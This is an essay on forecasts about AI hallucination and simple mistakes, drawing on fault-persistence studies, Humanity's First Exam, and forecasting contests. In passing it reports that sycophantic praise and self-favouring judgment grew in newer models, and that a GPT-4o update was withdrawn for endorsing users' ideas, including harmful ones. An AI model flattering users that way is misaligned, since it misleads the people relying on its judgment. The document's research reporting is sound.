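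A year after that, GPT-5 answered that "blueberry" contains three b's, when it contains two. The error was embarrassing because the word is so similar to "strawberry", which people had been joking about. If the model had learned the answer for "strawberry" from online discussion, that would not have helped with "blueberry". ChatGPT's router may also have sent such an easy-looking question to the fast model, which doesn't work through the letters. The article in The Argument reports similar failures in counting the P's in "Google" and the N's in the days of the week, when models could already solve historic problems in mathematics.

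Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, avoid the problem with famous words by having models count longer and longer runs of repeated symbols until they fail. The test records the length at which a model fails rather than a pass or a fail, so a developer can't fix the problem by teaching the model one more answer.

### What became of 50 known faults

A single example like "strawberry" can't show whether known faults usually disappear. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings about language models, most of them about weaknesses, and repeated each experiment on modern models. They used 20 large and small models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. Some were open for anyone to download.

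For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by model release date and took the line's value for 30 September 2026. They divided that value by the size of the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as it was and 0 means it has disappeared. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left. For example, a finding of errors in 50% of answers would count as expired if the fitted rate was 10% or lower.

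| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, fabricating citations, failing at arithmetic in other bases, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse, hallucination in niche domains, invented software packages, jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Praise that follows the user's preference, favoring one's own work when judging, uneven "random" numbers |

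The reversal curse is a language model's failure to use a fact in reverse. A model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules.

The faults that disappeared were mostly things the models had been unable to do, such as finding a fact in the middle of a long document. Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer held. Faults of judgment and taste were more likely to persist. One of the three faults that grew was praising what the user prefers, a form of flattery that training on human approval can encourage. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model was enthusiastic about any idea users had, including harmful ones, and admitted it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings.

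Of the findings about older models that no longer hold, the one about fabricated citations is the most closely related to the forecasts about hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, although some models still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets these results as showing that the best models invent no citations or almost none.

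A study from Deakin University falls between these two. Tech.co's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* reported in late 2025 that ChatGPT wrote six literature reviews on mental health with 176 citations, of which 35 (20%) were fake. The headline's "more than half" also includes real works cited with errors. The article gives the number of those as 141, but it must have been 64, since 77 citations were both real and accurate.

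The near-zero rate seems to conflict with HalluHard, in which models working without search often gave wrong references for research claims. HalluHard tested older models, but the type of question probably explains more of the difference. Many of its questions were about little-cited papers, while a model writing a literature review can choose to mention famous works. This fits the other verdict in Queen and Zou's table, that hallucination in niche domains has only weakened.

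A fault that the study counts as expired can still occur. In the citation study, a fifth of the original effect would still be 11% fake citations. The trend also covers all 20 models, so a fault can expire on average while staying strong in some of them. According to Gubailovsky's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, faults lasted about 16 months on average, from six weeks for thinking too long about simple arithmetic to more than three years for describing Black women as resilient. But Queen and Zou estimated a lifetime only for the faults that had expired. The average would be longer if it included the others, and about 60% of the faults were still noticeable two years after publication.

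Alexander's forecast of "a year or two" was therefore a good estimate for the faults that did go away. But Davis's objection to Alexander's test also applies to Queen and Zou's work. They started from already published faults, so they could measure how fast those disappeared but not how many new ones appeared.

Developers are also most likely to work on the faults that are widely cited. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems", and that new AI research can become outdated very quickly. Turner cites a paper from April 2026 which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The paper had tested only GPT-4o, which was almost two years old. Critics who rely on published lists of failures can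 easily be describing models that few people still use.

### An exam made of easy questions

Ordinary tests are a poor way to find out whether models have stopped making simple mistakes, because developers lose interest in a test once models do well on it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that the best score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from about 34% when the test was released to 96.8% some years later. The remaining errors get little attention, partly because some of them are faults in the answer key. Others are real mistakes, and the paper names recurring patterns in them, such as "first event bias" and "rounding up primes".

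Google DeepMind made a test of such mistakes in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a photograph and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test.

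The researchers began with social media posts mocking new models' mistakes. They sorted these and other examples into 23 basic abilities, such as counting objects or following an instruction not to use a certain word, and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be simple to explain and easy for people, and it had to have "shock value", meaning that a mistake by a leading model would look absurd. Each question then received three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This made 136 families of four questions, covering 20 of the 23 abilities.

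The researchers also tested each original question four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only the questions that any model got wrong even once. Scores on the exam are therefore not everyday error rates.

An unrelated experiment shows how large an effect such a choice can have. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 got worse after its release. The model answered about 93% of 2,336 test questions correctly on the first try. It scored 58% on 78 atypical questions, which NinjaHawk picked because the model sometimes got them right and sometimes missed them.

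Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the same distinction from older work on software, between tests meant to find faults and tests meant to estimate how reliable a product is for particular users. A test that imitates normal use may turn up fewer new faults, but it is better evidence of how often users will meet one. Humanity's First Exam was designed to find faults, and it can show that they exist and which models have fewer of them.

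### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models, some small and fast, and scored the results in several ways. The simplest score, pass@1, is the share of single tries that are correct. A model gets credit for a task under pass@k if at least one of k tries succeeds, and under pass^k only if all k succeed. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires consistent success across repeated tries and all the variations in a family.

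The top five models got 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weakest models could solve nearly every family at least some of the time but solved few of them consistently.

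Small error rates add up quickly when a model has to be right every time. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

With *p* = 0.98 and four tries, pass@4 is almost exactly 100%, while pass^4 is about 92%. A family has four questions, so four tries at each make 16 answers that all have to be right. The chance of that is

0.98^16 ≈ 0.72

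At 96% per answer it falls to 52%.

The published scores confirm that the exam requires more than one try at each question. One of the top five models gave correct answers 96% of the time but failed 19.5% of the families. With one try per question, each family would have only four answers, and a 4% error rate could make the model fail at most 16% of the families.

If errors were independent, the top five would have scored between 52% and 72%. They did much better because a model's errors tend to fall on the same questions. For example, a model that gives 16 answers in each of 100 families and gets 2% of them wrong makes 32 errors. If those errors were scattered at random, the model would fail about 28 families. If they came in groups of four, it would fail only eight and score 92%, about what GPT-6.2 Astra got.

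NinjaHawk's first round of questions shows the same thing more strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 93% of tries. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten about 75% of the questions right all four times and had mixed results on nearly all the others. Only about 3% of the questions had mixed results, so its pass^4, the share it got right all four times, was above 90%, close to its score for a single try. Many of the questions are at the level of graduate science or competition mathematics, and it probably lacked the ability to answer the ones it always missed.

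The top models all scored 100% on family pass@4 on Humanity's First Exam, so they had the ability to answer correctly but did not do so every time. For a user, this can be worse than consistent failure, because someone who has seen a model read a sign correctly has no reason to check the next reading.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors are independent, the model would fail more than half of tasks with 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or with 35 steps at 98%. Many jobs for AI agents are longer than that, but these error rates come from questions that the researchers chose for being troublesome. An agent can also notice and correct a mistake, which the exam doesn't allow.

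### Where the mistakes moved

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. According to Rojas, the most common types were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text, perhaps because the models had misread the pictures. A model can count the letters in "strawberry" by writing them out, but writing more about a photograph doesn't help much if the model missed one of the mugs.

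The language models that Alexander and Marcus argued about in 2022 could not read pictures, so nobody could have listed these mistakes. Marcus offered to bet on failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Of Kelly and colleagues' 136 families of questions, four are on common sense and physical reasoning and two are on cause and effect. The researchers' interests may have affected those numbers. But every original question had to make some model fail, so the small share may also mean that failures of this kind had become hard to find.

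Models now also score almost as well as people on some tests of trick questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, written to show that ordinary people could still beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested.

Models still make other simple mistakes. Hu and colleagues asked about scientists who are easily mistaken for one another, and found that every model family they tested, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, sometimes failed to use knowledge it had. Zewe, writing for MIT News, describes a study which found that a model can associate a sentence pattern with a subject and then answer from the pattern. Asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", it might reply "France", because the nonsense question has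 the same grammar as "Where is Paris located?" This mistake is similar to the ones Marcus listed, though it was not among them.

A developer can fix any particular mistake once it is known, by adding training examples, giving the model a tool or having it reason first. But the category of "simple mistakes" keeps changing, because it covers whatever people find easy and some current model gets wrong. A mistake leaves the category when developers fix it, and new ones enter when models take on new kinds of work. Google DeepMind allows for this in its exam by keeping 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and by offering $50,000 in prizes, paid in merchandise, to people who find everyday questions that models still get wrong. If future versions of the exam still include only questions that a model has got wrong, they will contain failures however good the models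 become.

A better measure of progress would be how long people have to search for a failure. Marcus suggested something similar in 2022 when he spoke of howlers per attempt. He and Davis had only about 150 examples from GPT-3, because OpenAI had not given them proper access, but they still found enough failures for an article. If a model fails one easy question in ten, a tester needs about ten tries to find a mistake. If it fails one in 10,000, a tester working alone may give up and call the problem solved, but ten million such questions a day would still produce about 1,000 mistakes, and users would post some of them online.

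## Why these forecasts ran high when forecasts of test scores ran low

Company heads predicted too early an end to errors, while people who forecast test scores for prizes mostly predicted scores that were too low. The best-known example is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000.

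MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognize what happens in a video. The fourth test measures how many small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection a model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered the pixels to fool it.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score | Error of the forecast |
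|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to almost double, but it rose sevenfold. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% probability.

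The only forecast that was too high was also the only one about reliability. The same forecasters, under the same rules, underestimated what models could do and overestimated how well models would withstand attempts to make them fail. They had nothing to sell and answered in numbers, so salesmanship and vague wording can't explain the difference. But the error was small, and the result was within the range they had thought possible. Resisting an attacker is also harder than answering an ordinary user. A commenter on Manifold's 2028 market expected developers to fix hallucination long before models could withstand deliberate attacks.

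Sam Altman's own forecasts have been both too high and too low. In October 2023, four months after his forecast in Delhi, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, points out that Altman had been one of those people. At the same conference in 2014, when he ran the startup fund Y Combinator, he had said that a computer doctor would "out-crunch the numbers" but that no system was anywhere near good at judgment, creativity or empathy.

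That was a description of 2014, not a forecast with a date, but it shows which abilities he thought came naturally to computers. Nine years later, GPT-4 could write bedtime stories but still got simple facts wrong. Anyone who assumes that computers are exact by nature will tend to see hallucination as a temporary defect. That assumption may have influenced Altman's answer in Delhi, though he said nothing there to confirm it.

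### Forecasts of factual accuracy that someone scored

Few people have forecast hallucination in a form that anyone can score. The most informative examples are two Metaculus questions that both opened on 12 June 2023. Forecasters were much too optimistic on the question about a fivefold reduction from GPT-4's level by June 2025. They were too pessimistic about a smaller improvement in *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), whose short name suggests that "significantly" meant about half as many hallucinations. They predicted 16 November 2024, but the question resolved six months earlier, as 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

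The crowd's two forecasts are hard to reconcile. It expected hallucinations to halve 20 months after GPT-4's release. A fivefold reduction takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 halvings, so at that pace it would have taken about 46 months, until early 2027. Yet, judging by its score, the crowd gave roughly a 72% chance of a fivefold reduction by June 2025. The halving actually took 14 months, but even at that pace the fivefold reduction would have come about five months after the deadline. Progress need not be steady, and the two forecasts may not date from the same month. Still, the forecasters seem to have thought a fivefold reduction would take only a little longer than a twofold one.

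The other questions are on Manifold. One asked whether hallucination would be "a fixed problem" by the end of 2025. An early trade, apparently from late 2023, moved the price from 33% to 31%, so Manifold traders were much less hopeful than the Metaculus crowd, though about a stricter standard. Another, *AI honesty #1*, asks whether AI will have stopped producing "random nonsense" by 2027, and its creator may resolve it by subjective impression. The market stood at 40% in one snapshot. One commenter objected that people produce random nonsense too.

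The best-defined question is Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model*. It resolves yes if a leading OpenAI model, without web access, abstains on SimpleQA at least five times as often as it answers wrongly. A model that got 60% of the questions right would have to get fewer than 7% wrong and abstain on the rest. GPT-5's reasoning model gave eight wrong answers for each abstention. The market stood at 59% in one snapshot, but only five people had traded on it, and it closes at the end of December 2026.

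Metaculus forecasters were therefore too high on one factuality question and too low on another. The evidence that forecasts of reliability ran high while forecasts of scores ran low comes mainly from comparing informal remarks about hallucination with formal predictions about tests. But informality alone doesn't explain why executives' casual remarks were too high, because researchers' casual remarks had been too low. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, recalls that AI experts had seemed even more pessimistic than the Hypermind forecasters in the contest's first year, but that this impression came from hallway conversations. Experts did well the following year, when they wrote down probabilities and could earn a little money for being right.

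### People with something to sell

Most of the people who forecast an end to hallucination had a commercial interest. Altman, Suleyman, Hoffman, Sutskever, Habib and Huang all ran or worked for companies with products to sell, and the legal publishers had products to sell too. OpenAI also hyped GPT-5 heavily.

Executives were also more optimistic than experts about AI in general, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI that was "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

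But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the optimism. The Metaculus forecasters and Scott Alexander, who expected bigger models to solve all the current problems, had no product but were still too optimistic. Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Orlick of Jasper did have products and were cautious about hallucination. Commercial interest should also have led OpenAI's executives to overpredict abilities as readily as reliability, but Altman was too pessimistic about how people would receive GPT-4, and Mira Murati's forecast of PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" arguably came true more than a year early.

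A 2022 forecasting tournament gives another reason for doubt. Its 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with strong records on questions of all kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four measures, and experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

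The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. So the participants were not cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen and carbon capture have to work cheaply and at scale, which arguably makes them more like a dependable product than a record test score.

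To isolate the effect of commercial interest, executives and outsiders would have to forecast the same error rates, with the same definitions and deadlines.

### Best performance and rare failures

Steinhardt's contest counted the highest credible score by any system that followed the rules, so one research group's success was enough, however many other systems failed. Hallucination, by contrast, concerns the worst answers that users get from a product. The record score is therefore a little like pass@k, which requires at least one success in k tries, with the whole field taking the tries. A reliable product has to do well on something closer to pass^k, which requires all k tries to succeed.

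A rise in a test score is also a poor guide to how much errors have fallen. Going from 50% to 90% adds 40 points and removes 80% of the errors. Removing 80% of the remaining errors adds only 8 points, taking the score to 98%, and doing so again adds 1.6, taking it to 99.6%. A commenter on Manifold made much the same point, writing that each extra nine of reliability, as in going from 90% to 99%, is "a technical leap".

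*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared progress in accuracy and reliability across 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks for AI agents. Its 12 reliability metrics measure how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats a task, how well it handles reworded instructions or a failing tool, how well it predicts its own errors, and how much harm its mistakes do. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability improved only slightly, and the leading developers' models were all at about the same level.

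Part of that gap comes from how they define reliability. To measure consistency, they take the share *p* of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average this over all tasks. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. So an agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time becomes less reliable by this measure. That makes sense for deciding whether to depend on an agent, but people who forecast fewer mistakes were predicting how often models would fail.

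*Safetywashing* (2024) reports that hallucination fell as models' general capabilities rose, both on a test of common misconceptions and on a test of recognizing hallucinations. If hallucination just followed capability, people who underestimated capability should also have been too pessimistic about hallucination. The Metaculus forecast of a halving fits this pattern, but the forecast of a fivefold reduction does not.

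The difference between best performance and rare failure fits Huang's forecast well, because a system that looks up an answer has to get every step right. It also fits what happened to simple mistakes, since the top models on Humanity's First Exam could solve every family of questions at least some of the time, but none solved all of them every time. The difference also helps explain why GPT-5 could keep up with the trend in task length and still annoy people.

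This explanation applies much less to closed-book questions, where the forecasts by Altman, Suleyman, Sutskever and Habib did badly. GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, so its errors there were not rare failures. Later models improved largely by declining to answer, so forecasters of these error rates had to predict what developers would reward in training as well as what models would be able to do.

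A forecasting contest could check this explanation by asking the same people to forecast both the best score on a test and the share of its questions that a model would get right on every try. If the explanation is correct, they should underestimate the best score more often than they underestimate the share.

### A number or "solved"

In most cases, the more measurable part of a forecast did better than the rest. Altman was arguably right that hallucination would get to "a much, much better place", but wrong that people would stop talking about it. His forecast of how big a step GPT-5 would be was close on one measure, but the rumor that GPT-5 would be AGI was wrong. If Marcus reported Suleyman's 20% standard correctly, models met it on a hard test only a few months after Suleyman's deadline, though his phrase "largely eliminated" sounds badly wrong. Most of the specific mistakes on Marcus's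 lists disappeared, as Alexander expected, but "all the current problems" did not.

Vague wording could explain more of the cases than commercial interest does, but it doesn't make a forecast too high by itself, because a generous judge could count a modest improvement as "solved". It does let a speaker have one standard in mind while listeners assume a stricter one. Sutskever's "completely" was not vague, and it was still too optimistic on any ordinary reading.

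The fivefold question on Metaculus is the best evidence that wording doesn't fully explain the high forecasts, since the crowd was overconfident even though the question gave a number. Researchers could measure the effect of wording by asking half of a group when hallucination will be "solved" and the other half when wrong answers will fall below a stated percentage on a named test. They would then have to ask the first half what percentage they meant by "solved".

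### Harder work

A forecast of a MATH score is about a fixed set of problems, but "hallucination" covers whatever people are asking models at the time, and those requests became more demanding. In 2023, people tested whether ChatGPT could name real references for a short literature review. By 2026, researchers were checking whether each claim in a multi-turn conversation was supported by the full text of the paper the model cited.

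Some forecasts look more accurate when judged on the older tasks. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent citations when given the prompts for which GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations. For that task, the 2023 forecasts were right about the direction and perhaps only a year or so early. What counts as a simple mistake keeps changing, which fits this explanation even better. GPT-5 fits it too, because people judged it against o3 and against expectations that had grown for more than two years.

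A rising standard cannot explain the legal publishers' claims, which described products already on sale. It also cannot explain why OpenAI's o3 gave about twice as many wrong answers as o1 on PersonQA, because both models were asked the same questions.

Running the 2023 tests on the models available at each deadline would show how much the standard had risen. If the rising standard were the main reason the forecasts failed, those models should pass the old tests and fail only newer ones. SimpleQA is too hard for this purpose, and a fair test would need ordinary questions from 2023.

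### The forecasts people remember

People remember a bold forecast that fails better than a cautious one that comes true. Marcus was still retelling Hoffman's three-month forecast two years later, while few people had reason to repeat Orlick's view that the technology would probably keep getting better. In the Associated Press article that made Altman's forecast famous, Bender, Daniela Amodei and Orlick all doubted there would be an easy fix. Taken together, the views quoted there suggest that opinion in 2023 was fairly cautious.

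Forecasts published as a complete list avoid this problem. The State of AI Report makes predictions each year and later grades all of them. Its *Predictions* lists 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. They cover companies, investors and governments as well as the technology, so they aren't a direct comparison. But they show that about a third of an informed forecaster's predictions can fail even when nobody has picked out the failures.

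Selection could explain why the forecasts by Altman, Suleyman and Hoffman and the GPT-5 rumor are prominent. It fits the forecasts by Sutskever and Habib less well, since those are much less famous and still failed. It cannot explain the results of the Metaculus questions or Steinhardt's contest, because the organizers chose those questions before anyone knew the answers. Measuring the effect of selection would require scoring every forecast about hallucination, including the forgotten ones, from, say, all the interviews that a few newspapers published in 2023.

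### Why there may be no conflict

The best MATH score in June 2022 was four times the forecast, but the system that achieved it still failed half the problems. The same person could have predicted far too low a score and far too early a date for models to stop making mistakes in mathematics. Both errors would follow from misjudging how scores rise, which is slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again when only the hardest problems remain.

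Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contains some evidence for such a curve. It scored the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the best score at the start was 72%, counting OpenAI's o3. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. That forecast implied that models would eliminate 58% of the remaining failures, and they eliminated about 33%. Some forecasters had argued that scores climb quickly to the top once they reach the steep part of the curve.

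Faulty questions probably weren't the reason, since estimates put their share at 5% to 10%. Epoch AI also found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the models it had run. Together, the models could solve most of the missed problems, but no single model could solve all of those.

Forecasts were too low on two tests where scores started lower. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the best score rose from 35% to 82%, against a forecast of 62%. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, it rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, against a forecast of 60%. Forecasts for two other tests, on hard mathematics and machine-learning research, were almost exactly right. Forecasters clearly overestimated only the score that started closest to the top, but five tests are too few to establish a rule.

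### How consistent the underprediction was

The same survey shows that forecasters did not always underestimate language models' abilities. Even the famous MATH forecast got its reputation for being too low partly because of timing. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, appeared on the day the forecast came due. One day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasters were still wrong to give almost no probability to a large jump.

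The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published a probability distribution for each of the two main tests, MATH and MMLU. The MATH result for June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile, so that forecast was somewhat too low. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again much too low. Its median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two existing methods should give 74.2%.

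Later accounts can omit this improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's experiment of 2021 to 2023 as showing that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. It quotes Steinhardt as saying that results lay in "the far right tail" of the forecasts, but he was describing only the first year.

Still, nearly all of the largest errors were underestimates. The forecasters whom Epoch AI scored predicted test scores well, and they expected much more of AI than most people did. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Yet even this group predicted combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. In January 2026, another forecaster predicted how long a software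 task AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March found the prediction too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the organizers also invited the executives, and asked about error rates as well as top scores, they could tell several of the explanations apart within two years.
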